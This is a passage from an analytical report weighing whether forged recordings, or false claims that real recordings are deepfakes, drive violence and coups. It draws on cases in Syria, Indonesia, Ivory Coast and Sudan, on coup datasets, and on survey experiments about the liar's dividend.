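The attackers appear to have believed the recording was real. In Middle East Forum's *The Recent Violence Against Druze in Syria*, Al-Tamimi, a researcher who has known Kiwan for years, describes calls to "defend the Prophet Muhammad's honour", and people who are unsure whether an insult is real have little reason to answer such a call. The attribution to Kiwan was also plausible. Al-Tamimi remembers him writing and sharing posts critical of Islam and the Prophet before Assad fell. Someone who had seen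 those posts could reasonably have believed the clip and thought Kiwan's denial was a lie.

But belief in the clip does not explain why the gunmen attacked Jaramana. Kiwan came from Suwayda, and the residents of this Damascus suburb had nothing to do with the recording. Al-Tamimi suggests that the gunmen chose Jaramana because it lies apart from the main Druze territory and because they wanted revenge for a security incident there in March. A senior Druze source told Rudaw that the attackers were using the audio as a pretext. A student in Homs could have been sincerely outraged by the recording while a commander in Mleiha saw it as an opportunity.

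Some of the heaviest fighting in Ashrafiyat Sahnaya came the day after the ministry cleared Kiwan, which suggests that mistaken belief about him was not all that kept the gunmen fighting. The evidence is rough, but many of the gunmen supported the new government, so its ministry was about as credible an examiner as they were likely to get.

The case is an imperfect test because the ministry cleared Kiwan in hesitant language while praising the anger against him, and by then both sides had deaths to avenge. A firm statement on Monday afternoon might have kept some men at home. The forgery therefore explains fairly well why the attack began that night, but it explains the attack's scale much less well. The scale had more to do with militias that the state did not control and Druze resentment at demands to disarm while Sunni factions kept their weapons.

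If Kiwan had really said those things, a recording of them would probably have had the same effect. The same calls would have gone out, and the same gunmen could have come. The forger supplied a provocation that no Druze cleric had supplied.

### False videos in Suwayda, July 2025

Far more people died in Suwayda that July, over 1,700 by the Commission of Inquiry's conservative count. The conflict began when gunmen robbed and beat a Druze merchant on 11 July. Druze fighters abducted Bedouin men the next day, and further kidnappings led to shelling and then a government offensive. No recording started the conflict, but false ones mattered later, when several thousand tribal fighters arrived from across Syria between 17 and 19 July. The fighters looted and burned nearly every home in 35 villages.

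Social media channels influential among the tribes had been publishing videos of supposed Druze atrocities. Two of these were cheapfakes that paired real footage with a false caption. One showed members of Islamic State throwing people off buildings in Mosul, Iraq, in 2015, but the people who shared it said the killers were Druze. The other, filmed in Suwayda, showed the bodies of a woman and a headless child. People presented it as proof that Druze fighters were beheading Bedouin children, but the Commission found that a projectile had severed the child's head.

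The Commission concludes that misinformation played an important role, particularly in mobilising the tribal fighters. It does not estimate how many would have come without it, which would be difficult. Druze armed groups had killed Bedouin civilians and driven others from their homes, so an accurate account would also have given the tribes a reason to march.

Ambiguity probably helped the false videos succeed. Communications in the province were disrupted from 15 to 21 July, so people outside could not easily check a claim by calling a relative. If the people who acted on the videos were certain, it was partly because they had no better information. The effects of certainty and ambiguity are therefore harder to separate here than in Jaramana, where Kiwan's denial was available within a day.

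### The Indonesian finance minister and the teachers

On 7 August 2025 Indonesia's finance minister, Sri Mulyani Indrawati, gave a speech in Bandung that covered the budget for teachers and lecturers. A clip then spread in which she seemed to call teachers a burden on the state. On 19 August she called the clip a hoax and a deepfake, but Tempo's *Sri Mulyani Denies Video Calling Teachers State Burden* (2025) reports that she also said someone had spliced together parts of her speech. Her ministry's spokesman also told ANTARA that it was both a deepfake and an edited excerpt.

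The clip may have been a cheapfake, since splicing does not require AI, or someone may have inserted a synthetic phrase into a real recording. It also distorted what she had said in the speech, where she described the low pay of teachers and lecturers as a challenge for state finances and asked whether the public should share the cost. VOI's *The Real Burden Of The State Is Corruptors, Not Teachers* points out that neither she nor the ministry denied everything in the recording. A correction is less effective when the person making it has to explain that she said something similar.

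In the early hours of 31 August 2025, a crowd looted the house of Indonesia's finance minister, Sri Mulyani, near Jakarta. On 19 August she had denied that a clip of her was real. There is little evidence that the clip led to the looting, though writers on disinformation often mention the two together. AFP's *Indonesian finance minister's home looted as protest anger grows* (2025) connects the unrest to financial perks for members of parliament and to the death of Affan Kurniawan, a motorcycle taxi driver whom a police vehicle ran over during a protest on 28 August.

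There were deeper grievances too. Tempo's editorial *Problems remaining after the looting of Sri Mulyani's residence* (2025) blames layoffs, falling purchasing power and expensive government programmes, and does not mention the clip. A finance minister is an obvious target for anger about these problems.

Looters had already entered the homes of three other politicians, the members of parliament Ahmad Sahroni, Eko Patrio and Uya Kuya (Republika, 2025). The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Elites vs. Ordinary People* describes a similarly false clip, an old video of Uya Kuya dancing that someone reposted with a caption implying that he was mocking people who thought three million rupiah a day was a lot of money. False clips may therefore have influenced which houses the crowds attacked, although they did not start the protests.

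The looters' behaviour adds little support for the forgery explanation. According to Investortrust's *Looting at Finance Minister Sri Mulyani’s Home Reveals Coordinated Pattern* (2025), they came in waves at about 1 a.m. and 3 a.m. and appeared to act on signals. Organisers could have used anger about teachers to recruit people, but the looters could also have come to steal furniture. Republika reports that one man who filmed himself was simply proud of what he was taking.

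### The coup that did not happen in Ivory Coast

False recordings can also reach millions of people without anyone acting on them. In May 2025 social media users falsely claimed that soldiers had overthrown Ivory Coast's president, Alassane Ouattara. The earliest popular post identified in the BBC's *Why 'pan-Africanist' influencers pushed rumours of a coup* (2025) came from Harouna Sawadogo, a pro-government activist in neighbouring Burkina Faso. On 19 May Sawadogo urged Ivorian soldiers to rebel, and an hour later he posted a video with the claim that they had. The gunfire in the video came from fighting between India and Pakistan, and it got more than 800,000 views on TikTok.

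Accounts in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa then repeated the story in English. The footage that fact-checkers had traced to 2011 showed the arrest of a previous president, Laurent Gbagbo. According to Fact-check Ghana, Ivory Coast's cybersecurity agency denied the rumours on 22 May. New false videos kept appearing afterwards. There was no coup and no sign that any unit had mutinied.

The main reason is probably that most of the audience was abroad. DUBAWA (2025) found that many of the posts came from pages run outside the country. The BBC spoke to a consultant in Abidjan, the largest city, who heard the coup rumour when friends overseas asked if she was safe. She was worried, but she could check the street from her window. Abidjan was calm apart from an altercation between transport workers and court police, which DAIDAC's *Inside the Coup that Never Happened* identifies as a source of the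 confusion. The internet still worked, and Ouattara soon appeared at a cabinet meeting.

The posts also failed as an attempt at the bluff that Singh calls "making a fact". Officers in Abidjan could check the claim by telephoning other barracks, and the influencers announcing the coup were abroad and had no troops for them to join. Some viewers elsewhere believed the story, and a South African activist still insisted in June that the coup had taken place. Their belief had no effect because they had no way to act on it.

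### What earlier research on rumours found

Crowds killed people over false stories long before anyone could forward a recording. For *The Deadly Ethnic Riot* (2001), the political scientist Donald Horowitz studied about 150 riots in some 50 countries and 50 comparison cases. Rumours often preceded the violence. They typically accused the future victims of aggression, and many described secret plots or outrages that were hard to check.

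Horowitz treats such rumours as part of how a crowd prepares to attack. The rumours justify violence that some people already want and strengthen whoever proposes the most extreme action. On this view, removing one rumour may not prevent a riot, because people who are ready to fight will accept another. Horowitz also argues that riots require hostility between the groups, an event that enrages people, a belief that killing is justified and little fear of punishment.

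The clip attributed to Kiwan provoked the anger, but it did not create the other conditions for violence, which included old prejudice against the Druze, a ministry that praised the public's zeal, and guards who reportedly let the gunmen through. In Ivory Coast, the false videos showed soldiers and gunfire but gave people in Abidjan no neighbour to blame, and anyone who acted on them would have faced the army.

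In *Rumor Has It* (2017), Kelly Greenhill and Ben Oppenheim investigated why people believe some rumours and reject others. They surveyed residents of areas of Thailand and the Philippines where insurgents were active. People were more likely to accept a rumour if it fitted their worldview, if they felt threatened, and if they had heard it before. Education, income, age and gender were less consistent predictors.

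All three conditions were present around Damascus in April 2025. Some Sunnis already thought that the Druze hated Islam, the two sides had fought two months earlier, and people constantly repeated the accusation on social media. The weak results for education suggest that teaching people to spot fakes would have limited value while they still felt threatened. But the survey measured belief, not violence, so it cannot show how many people would attack anyone because of what they believed.

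### What a recording adds to a rumour

A recording makes people feel they can judge an accusation without trusting the person who passes it on. If they are only told that a cleric has insulted the Prophet, they may ask who says so. Hearing the insult makes them feel like witnesses, even though they still rely on a stranger's caption to identify the speaker. The Mosul video worked the same way, because viewers saw real murders but had to trust someone else's claim about who the killers were.

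Blasphemy may be a special case because playing a recording of it repeats the offence, whereas a rumour only reports it. Listeners can become furious at the words before they think about who spoke them, and the words remain offensive even if the accused person denies saying them.

Recordings also help people coordinate, because everyone who plays a clip hears the same words, whereas a spoken rumour changes as it spreads. The resulting common knowledge can help both mobs and mutinous officers act together.

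None of the cases shows how large these effects are. Measuring them would require comparing similar accusations with and without recordings in equally tense places. The riots Horowitz studied show that violence can break out without a recording.

Unlike a rumour about a secret plot, a recording gives the people it accuses something to test. Kiwan could offer his own voice for comparison, and fact-checkers could find the original footage of Gbagbo's arrest. But somebody has to make the comparison and persuade the right people of the result before the gunmen set out, and in Jaramana they had about a day to do it.

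## Incident counts, coup statistics and a study of public comments in Sudan

The disputes over Bongo, Maliki and Kiwan became well known partly because a coup attempt or fighting followed, so they cannot show how often a disputed recording is followed by neither. Categorized public comments, tallies of AI incidents and records of coup attempts give a broader view, although nobody compiled them to test whether doubt about recordings causes instability.

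### How Mohamed chose and coded the comments

Mohamed compared replies to posts on X from the first year of Sudan's war. The original selection included deepfakes, genuine recordings that someone had called fake, and an authentic video for comparison. Mohamed dropped one post because its recording already carried a deepfake label, so the replies showed little about how people react to a fake when they first see it. Mohamed also dropped the posts about Hemedti's reported death because the first one was hard to trace and opinion had shifted over time.

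The published results cover two posts, neither of which is the authentic video. Without results for that video as a comparison, it is hard to tell whether a high level of distrust is a reaction to claims about AI or is typical of political replies in Sudan.

For each post, Mohamed collected roughly the 100 most-liked text replies, left out those with profanity, and classified the rest as trusting, distrusting, indifferent or irrelevant. A few expressed uncertainty. Mohamed then gave each distrusting reply one to three labels for its reasons, and went through the replies three times to make the labels consistent, but reports no measure of agreement between independent coders.

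"Distrusting" covers any reply that rejected either the recording or the story around it, including replies from people who thought a recording was real but objected to the caption.

### The cloned recording of General Burhan

In March 2024 the news presenter Jonny Gould posted a recording in which Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the commander of Sudan's army, seemed to order an attack on civilians and tell soldiers to occupy their homes. Beam Reports found that the recording was AI-generated. Gould's caption described Burhan as the head of the Muslim Brotherhood in Sudan, so readers could dispute that claim without considering the audio.

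Of the 106 replies, 82.1% were distrusting and 9.4% trusting. Few of the distrusting replies mentioned AI.

| Reason for distrust | Share of all reasons | Approximate number of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of Gould or his motives | 37% | 54 |
| Errors or inconsistencies in the story | 19.2% | 28 |
| Accepts the recording but rejects the story | 16.4% | 24 |
| Support for Burhan or the army | 15.1% | 22 |
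| AI or fabrication | 10.3% | 15 |
| Other | 2.1% | 3 |

The last column is a reconstruction from Mohamed's percentages, which fit a total of 146 reasons across 87 distrusting replies. If that total is right, about 17% of the distrusting replies mentioned AI or fabrication. That is somewhat higher than the 10.3% share of reasons, but still a small minority.

The 24 replies that accepted the recording are more worrying. With the 10 trusting replies, they bring the number of people who may have believed the clone to 34 of 106, or about a third. That is an upper limit, because Mohamed's group of 24 also includes people who attacked the story without commenting on the recording. But some clearly took the audio as real. One defended an order that existed only in the synthetic recording, arguing that the buildings Burhan supposedly mentioned stood near military sites and that the army might as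 well use them, since the Rapid Support Forces would bomb them anyway.

Believing a forgery therefore did not always turn people against its target. Burhan's supporters could reject the recording, or accept it and excuse what he seemed to say. The forgery explanation applies only when people believe a recording and are angered by it, so counting believers alone would exaggerate the danger.

Mohamed warns that the high level of distrust is misleadingly reassuring. Many people rejected the post because they disliked its source, so a similar clone from a source they trusted might have fooled them.

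### Ardol's failed denial

The other post was Mubarak Ardol's July 2023 statement calling the leaked recording of himself and other politicians an AI fabrication. He argued that their voices were publicly available and that AI had advanced enough for opponents to imitate them. Of 105 replies, 96 (91.4%) distrusted him, three (2.9%) expressed uncertainty and two (1.9%) believed him.

People who distrusted Ardol correctly thought the recording was real, so his attempt to gain a liar's dividend failed with them. Distrust meant the opposite here of what it meant for Gould's post.

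Disbelief that AI was involved accounted for 35.2% of the reasons, or about 45 of the 96 distrusting replies. Some of these people gave arguments that were sensible in 2023. One pointed out that three people were talking, with a satellite navigation device in the background, and that two of the voices overlapped in a way AI could not easily produce at the time. Others noticed inside jokes and local jargon.

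Other replies gave reasons that would work against a denial whatever technology was available. Calls for Ardol to stand by his words made up 23.4% of the reasons, and distrust of him personally made up 16.4%. Another 5.5% were that he was too unimportant for anyone to bother faking. Mohamed's results suggest, but cannot prove, that a politician with a better reputation might have had more success with the same claim.

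The replies also cannot show whether the denial gave Ardol's allies an excuse to stay loyal. Survey experiments suit this question better because they can compare people who see a denial with similar people who don't.

Mohamed notes that fewer people believed Ardol's false claim than believed Gould's fake recording. The difference is eight replies, and the posts probably had different audiences, since the quoted replies to Gould are in English and those to Ardol are in Arabic.

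### What people leave out of their comments

Ranking replies by likes shows which ones active users favoured, but an organised faction can push the replies it prefers to the top. Mohamed kept replies with hashtags associated with the army's supporters and counted them as support for Burhan. People who comment may also be more political than those who only read, and X's algorithm had already influenced who saw each post. Sudanese WhatsApp groups, which Mohamed describes as incubators of disinformation, cannot be studied this way.

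A more serious problem for the ambiguity explanation is that people who are unsure have little reason to post. Only three of the replies to Ardol expressed uncertainty, but this is weak evidence that few people were uncertain. Mohamed also acknowledges that uncertainty was difficult to identify in comments. In a survey, everyone can be asked directly, as Beam Reports did about Hemedti.

The study gives better evidence about how people justify their judgments in public. Commenters relied on the source, the speaker's reputation and their own political loyalties at least as much as on signs of AI. Mohamed reports that Sudanese fact-checkers are frequently accused of bias, and this habit may help explain why.

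### Why a third of WITNESS's cases is not a third of all recordings

WITNESS (2026) reports that about one-third of the cases its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force has analysed involved authentic media falsely labelled as AI-generated. Agunwa and Cobbinah give the same share for cases sent to the Force in 2024, but they describe that third more narrowly, as attempts by politicians to discredit authentic content. WITNESS's broader description could include viewers' honest mistakes as well as attempts to gain a liar's dividend. Neither source gives the number of cases.

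The share depends heavily on how recordings reach the experts. Someone must first doubt a recording, and a newsroom that can't resolve the doubt must know whom to ask. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's guide *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, the Force has limited capacity and intensively analyses clips with a high potential impact. It works mostly with fact-checkers and local journalists who have little access to detection tools, and is less likely to take requests from large newspapers with their own investigators. In its pilot year it analysed dozens of clips and chose six cases involving elections or human rights for deeper investigation. Four of the six were audio fakes.

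Most recordings that everybody accepts never enter this process, and neither do most fakes that a local journalist can quickly expose. The mix of real and fake recordings among the remaining cases is therefore a poor guide to the mix among recordings in general.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine recordings in circulation | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Fakes in circulation | 100 | 5,000 |
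| Genuine recordings sent to experts | 20 | 20 |
| Fakes sent to experts | 40 | 40 |
| Genuine share of the experts' cases | One-third | One-third |

In country A, fakes are rare but hard to expose, so journalists send 40% of them to the experts. In country B, half of all recordings are fake, but most of the fakes are so crude that journalists send fewer than 1% of them. The experts see the same share of genuine recordings in both countries.

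Incident counts can also miss denials that take little effort to make. During Ghana's 2024 campaign, according to Agunwa and Cobbinah, media outlets stamped "FAKE NEWS" on forged news graphics that carried their logos. Politicians' supporters then copied them, stamping any unfavourable graphic, true or not. Few newsrooms would ask forensic specialists to examine every graphic stamped this way.

The one-third share shows that people falsely claim that recordings are AI-generated often enough to take up much of a small group of specialists' time. It does not indicate whether the public believed those claims or whether unrest followed.

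### Tallies of AI in elections

Tallies of election incidents cover more countries, but they mostly count uses of AI, so they can miss cases where someone calls a genuine recording fake.

CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites a count for 2024 by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a global scientific organisation, which found 215 incidents across 50 countries with competitive national elections. India and the United States had 30 each, together 28% of the total. CIVICUS calls all 215 electoral disinformation, but it also reports that 38% of the incidents involving national parties and candidates were beneficial, including efforts to reach voters or make material accessible. Fewer than 215 incidents were therefore deceptive.

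Other incidents must be missing from the counts. No AI use was recorded in a fifth of the countries, mostly those with small populations. CIVICUS suggests that limited press coverage, low internet access and restrictions on speech may explain the low counts. These conditions are common in fragile states, where a lack of recorded incidents may mean only that nobody was able to report them. Madagascar was among the countries with the fewest recorded incidents in 2024, and its army took power the next year.

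The Knight Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, reviewed 78 cases that the magazine WIRED collected during the 2024 elections and found no deceptive intent in 39 of them. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers examined on its platforms. Journalists tend to collect striking examples, while Meta's figure depends on what fact-checkers chose to check and on the company's willingness to publish it. Still, these sources suggest there were fewer deceptive deepfakes than many people had predicted. Van Damme (2025) concludes that the feared "deepfake election" did not happen and that cheapfakes remained more common in the Global South.

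CIVICUS found no comprehensive count for 2025, partly because news coverage had declined. A study of one country avoids some of the problems of case collections by starting with ordinary posts. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week of the vote, and it flagged 5.9% of the images. Politically harmful deepfakes accounted for only 0.1% of all views on X, although realistic fabricated images attracted more views than most other political fakes.

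Livernoche and colleagues tested their detector on images from the same platforms, so its errors can be estimated. It passed 99.2% of genuine images and caught 77.9% of fakes. If those rates held throughout, the true share of AI images was about 6.6%, and roughly one in eight flagged images was genuine, because even a very low false positive rate produces many mistakes when most images are real.

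The Canadian figures are not a guide to Sudan or Iraq. They cover images but not audio, and the study uses "deepfake" for any AI-generated image, including political cartoons and pictures unrelated to politics. It did not look for genuine images that people dismissed as fake. The study is most useful as a model, because it counts cases against a known total. A similar sample from a fragile state could show what share of genuine political recordings people dispute.

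There is no comparable figure yet for Hungary's 2026 election. WITNESS describes a mix of inflammatory AI content, satire and obvious fakes, including animated vegetables endorsing political messages, but gives no total. It argues that obvious fakes can still reinforce a political story through repetition. If so, counting only the clips that fool people would miss part of AI's influence, though that part doesn't depend on anyone being unsure whether a clip is real.

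### Coup attempts since 2019

Coup datasets count a more clearly defined outcome. Powell and Thyne (2026) define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. Because attempts must be overt, the definition excludes plots that a government says it discovered in advance. This exclusion matters because governments sometimes invent plots to justify arrests.

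Their data contain 491 coup attempts from 1950 to 2023, 245 of them successful. That is about four attempts per 100 country-years, based on more than 12,000 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). The *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The totals differ because the projects cover different periods and use different definitions.

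Index on Censorship lists the 13 African coup attempts that Powell and Thyne recorded from 2021 to 2023, eight of which succeeded. Seven more attempts, in Gabon and Sudan in 2019, Mali in 2020, Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Benin in 2025, and Niger in August 2026, bring the African total since January 2019 to 20, of which 12 succeeded. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) counts 11 coups from 2020 to 2025, which matches the 12 successes once Sudan's 2019 coup is added. With Myanmar in 2021 and Bolivia in 2024, the world total is at least 22 attempts.

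Borderline events could raise that number, and the latest entry is provisional. Young soldiers revolted against Niger's ruling general, Abdourahamane Tchiani, on 28 and 29 August 2026. AP (2026) called the revolt an apparent mutiny. Janes' *Attempted coup in Niger very likely expands division between army and government* (2026) called it a coup attempt because the soldiers attacked the presidential palace, the national television station and an airbase. Powell and Thyne have entered it tentatively and say they will substantially revise their data.

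Gabon in January 2019 is the only one of the 22 attempts (about 5%) in which the plotters are known to have cited a disputed recording. The number in which plotters cited doubt about a recording's authenticity may be zero, since the soldiers in Gabon presented the video as evidence of illness. Both counts are minimums because neither dataset is designed to record what plotters said about videos, and a complete search of their statements might find another case.

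The choice of starting date also favours the ambiguity explanation. The Gabon attempt took place on 7 January 2019, so a count that began a month later would include 21 attempts, with none known to fit the explanation. Writers became interested in disputed recordings partly because of Gabon, and starting a count with the case that suggested a pattern can easily make the pattern look stronger.

### What recent plotters wanted

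Recent coups had other causes that are easier to identify. *Beyond Coup Events* (2026), from the United Nations Development Programme, separates long-standing weaknesses from political tensions that build over several years and from immediate triggers.

In Madagascar, repeated water and electricity cuts brought young people onto the streets on 25 September 2025. The government imposed curfews. An army unit sided with the protesters on 11 October and announced three days later that it was taking power. In Guinea-Bissau, both presidential camps expressed confidence in victory after the election of 23 November 2025, and the opposition candidate claimed to have won. Senior officers detained the president the day before the results were due. UNDP does not mention a disputed recording in its account of either coup.

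Madagascar had the kind of institutions that should make authenticity disputes dangerous. UNDP scores public trust in its judiciary at 0.081 out of 10, the lowest in Africa, so few people would have trusted a court to rule on a disputed video of the president. But the government fell without such a video, over power failures that people experienced directly.

Niger's revolt seems to have grown out of anger at worsening attacks by militants. Tchiani's whereabouts were unclear during the fighting, and state television interrupted its live broadcasts, so rumours about whether he was alive could have spread. AP mentions no dispute over a recording. Soldiers had already taken officers hostage and were firing at sensitive sites, which gave other units more direct evidence about the state of the government than a video would have.

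These cases show that coups can happen without disputed recordings, even in countries with very weak institutions. Such disputes may still make a coup more likely, and estimating by how much would require comparing places with and without them.

The theory of ambiguity also predicted that incidents would increase as the public learned about deepfakes. In a mid-2023 Ipsos survey of more than 21,000 people in 29 countries, summarised by CIVICUS, three-quarters already thought AI made it easier to produce realistic fake news. In the seven coup attempts since then, no plotters are known to have cited a disputed recording. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because seven is a small number and South Africa was the only African country surveyed.

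### Could Gabon's timing have been a coincidence?

Africa's 54 countries had 20 coup attempts in about 7.7 years, or roughly one in every 1,100 country-weeks. A coup attempt is therefore unlikely to fall by chance in the week after any particular disputed video, but the chance of this happening at least once grows with the number of videos. If Africa had 300 disputed videos in that period and none had any effect, there would still be about a 24% chance that a coup attempt would follow at least one of them within a week.

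The figure of 300 is a guess, and the calculation treats every country and week as equally risky. All 20 attempts took place in 11 countries, with four in Sudan and three in Niger. Disputed recordings probably also cluster in countries with sick leaders, contested elections or wars, so chance would bring recordings and coups together more often than the calculation suggests. The plotters' reference to the video makes coincidence less plausible in Gabon, but they might still have attempted a coup without it.

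Coup records also leave out most of the other harms that disputed recordings might cause. The attack on Jaramana, the legal stalemate in Manipur and the arson in Baghdad were not coups. A finding that plotters rarely cite recordings is weak evidence of how often recordings contribute to riots or erode trust in courts.

### A dataset that could separate the explanations

A better dataset would begin with the disputes and follow each one forward, whether or not anything happened. Researchers would choose a group of countries in advance and monitor broadcasters, social media and, with users' consent, messages forwarded from private groups. They would log every political recording whose authenticity somebody publicly questioned, along with the following details:

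- **Timing.** When the recording appeared, when public doubt began and when any finding came out, to the hour where possible.
- **Status.** Whether the recording was genuine, forged or still unknown, with the evidence for that judgment and the examiner's identity.
- **Belief.** What soldiers, party members and ordinary citizens thought at the time, from surveys that offered "unsure" as an answer.
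- **Existing danger.** Earlier coups, election disputes, protests, a leader's absence and any signs of a plot before the recording appeared.
- **Outcome.** Protests, killings, desertions, resignations and coup attempts over the following weeks, recorded by people who did not know whether there had been a dispute.

The researchers would also need comparison cases. These could include similar absences by a president with no video or with a video that people accepted, and, for leaked recordings, leaks that the accused admitted were real. More unrest after disputed recordings than after equally damaging accepted ones would support the ambiguity explanation, while more unrest after forgeries that people believed would support the forgery explanation.

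Coup attempts alone would be too rare to show whether disputes over recordings affect political stability. A country with a 5% yearly risk of a coup attempt has a monthly risk of about 0.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that monthly risk at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 5,800 disputes and as many comparison months. About 260 of each would be enough to detect a tenfold increase. Protests and desertions are more frequent, so researchers could detect changes in them with fewer disputes.

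Even with a large dataset, researchers would struggle to separate a dispute's effect from that of the crisis around it, because people are more likely to question recordings when they already distrust the government. The limited capacity of expert groups might help solve this problem. If the Rapid Response Force turned away some suitable cases only because its specialists were busy, those disputes should otherwise resemble the ones it accepted. Comparing later unrest in the two groups would then help to show whether a timely finding calms people. The comparison would work only if the Force did not give priority to the most dangerous cases, so in practice it might have to choose cases by lottery.

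## Survey experiments: what denial and doubt do to voters

Survey experiments randomly assign which participants see a denial or a warning, so they give better evidence of cause and effect than case reports or comment counts, but only about how people answer survey questions. Most experiments on disputed political recordings took place in the United States or Western Europe.

### Five experiments on false denials

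In *The Liar’s Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) report the first experiments on whether false denials help politicians. They surveyed 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made an offensive or embarrassing remark, usually about race, ethnicity or gender. The four, listed in the article’s supplement, *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”*, were Jesse Jackson and John Murtha, both Democrats, and Tim James and Todd Akin, both Republicans. Some participants watched a clip of about ten seconds, while others read the remark.

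Most participants then read a response that the researchers had written for the politician. One kind of denial invoked uncertainty; Williamson quotes it in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* as "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The other rallied supporters by blaming the politician's opponents for the story. A comparison group saw no response, as if the politician had stayed silent.

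Participants said how willing they would be to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. Schiff and colleagues combined the answers into one index and measured changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group past about 8% of the other participants.

| Form of the scandal | Date | Compared with | Effect of invoking uncertainty | Effect of rallying supporters |
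|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | February 2021 | Silence | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Text | November 2022 | Silence | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| Text, four experiments combined | 2021–2022 | Silence | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Video | February 2021 | Silence | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | November 2022 | Silence | Not significant | +0.14 |
| Text | October 2021 | Apology | +0.10 | Not tested |

In February 2021, 44% of respondents who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial.

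Many of the people who changed their view after a denial became neutral rather than supportive. Among independents in one of the November 2022 experiments, the denial that invoked uncertainty reduced the share of opponents from 53% to 35%. The neutral share rose from 31% to 44%, and the share of supporters only from 16% to 21%. This shift is most useful to a politician who mainly needs angry people to stay at home.

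The rallying denial raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the opposing party, so party loyalty cannot fully explain its effect. Schiff and colleagues had expected it to work mainly on the politician's own party. In Sudan, by contrast, Mubarak Ardol's denial failed with nearly everyone whose reply Mohamed classified.

### Does mentioning misinformation help a liar?

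Politicians denied scandals long before they could blame AI, so a fair test has to compare denials that blame AI with ordinary ones. In October 2021, Schiff and colleagues gave 2,996 people a text report of a scandal, followed by an apology, a plain denial or a denial that invoked uncertainty.

Invoking uncertainty won more support than apologising. The plain denial did not do significantly better than the apology, but the two denials differed by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that mentioning misinformation makes a lie work better. Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may also have become more effective now that people know how much false material circulates. If so, comparing two denials made in the same year would not reveal the change.

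It is also unclear how the denials worked. Schiff and colleagues expected them to make people doubt the scandal, but in three of the four comparisons with silence, they found no significant effect on belief. For the fourth, they asked a clearer question, whether the politician "really said" the words. After silence, 44% agreed, compared with 36% after the denial that invoked uncertainty and 35% after the rallying one. More people also gave the middle answer after the denials. The denials probably worked partly by creating doubt and partly in other ways, perhaps by making the politician look willing to fight the media.

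None of the denials significantly reduced general trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was already low, at 23% to 33% in the groups that saw no response. It was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the denial that invoked uncertainty than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming what journalists had reported. A single denial does not seem to make Americans stop trusting the media, but the experiments did not test the effect of many denials by the same politician.

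### Why video was harder to deny

In February 2021, neither denial produced a significant gain against video, and both did significantly worse than they had against text. People may find it harder to disbelieve something they have watched. The wording may also have mattered, because the politician had to claim that someone had made a deepfake after a video, but only had to call the story false after a text report.

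The rallying denial did work against video in November 2022. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in the earlier experiment. The later survey also came just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and used a different and more attentive panel. Any of these differences could explain the change, but so could chance, since this was the only one of four tests against video to show a gain.

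The other results for video do not prove that a denial has no effect. For the denial that invoked uncertainty, *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”* reports an estimated effect of 0.06 standard deviations in November 2022, excluding the question about donations. The margin of error runs from about -0.04 to 0.17, so a modest benefit remains possible.

These surveys also predate the spread of easy-to-use tools for making deepfakes, as Williamson notes. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) warn in a later commentary, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, that claims of forgery might work better as people become more familiar with synthetic video. Anyone can now make such video from a short written description, so the results for video are probably the least reliable guide to 2026.

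A newer, much smaller experiment is consistent with that warning. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state legislators slurring their words during a speech. Participants read that the politician was allegedly drunk, then read either an invented apology or an invented claim that the clip was a deepfake. They rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7. The two politicians averaged 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

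The difference was large, but the apology may have caused much of it because it admitted the misconduct. Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so their finding does not contradict the earlier results for video. Participants who read the deepfake claim found the clip more suspicious, but that suspicion accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings (0.20 of 1.22 points).

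The study's conditions also made a false denial easier to believe. Most participants were students, and they did not know the politicians or how either normally spoke. As with Ali Bongo's address, a viewer could see that something was wrong without knowing the cause. Even after an apology that accepted the clip as real, participants rated one politician's video 4.09 on average, on a scale where 4 meant "undecided" about whether it had been manipulated. Some of that doubt may have come from the survey, which included a definition of deepfakes just before the question.

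### Doubt without a denial

People can also become unsure without anyone denying anything. An early British experiment, published in 2020, tested this with a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama seems to call Donald Trump an insulting name. In the full video, the comedian Jordan Peele reveals that the voice and face are fake. The researchers showed 2,005 people either the full video or one of two short versions that ended before the reveal, then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

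| Version | Said yes | Did not know |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds, no explanation | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26 seconds, no explanation | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full video with explanation | 16.9% | 27.5% |

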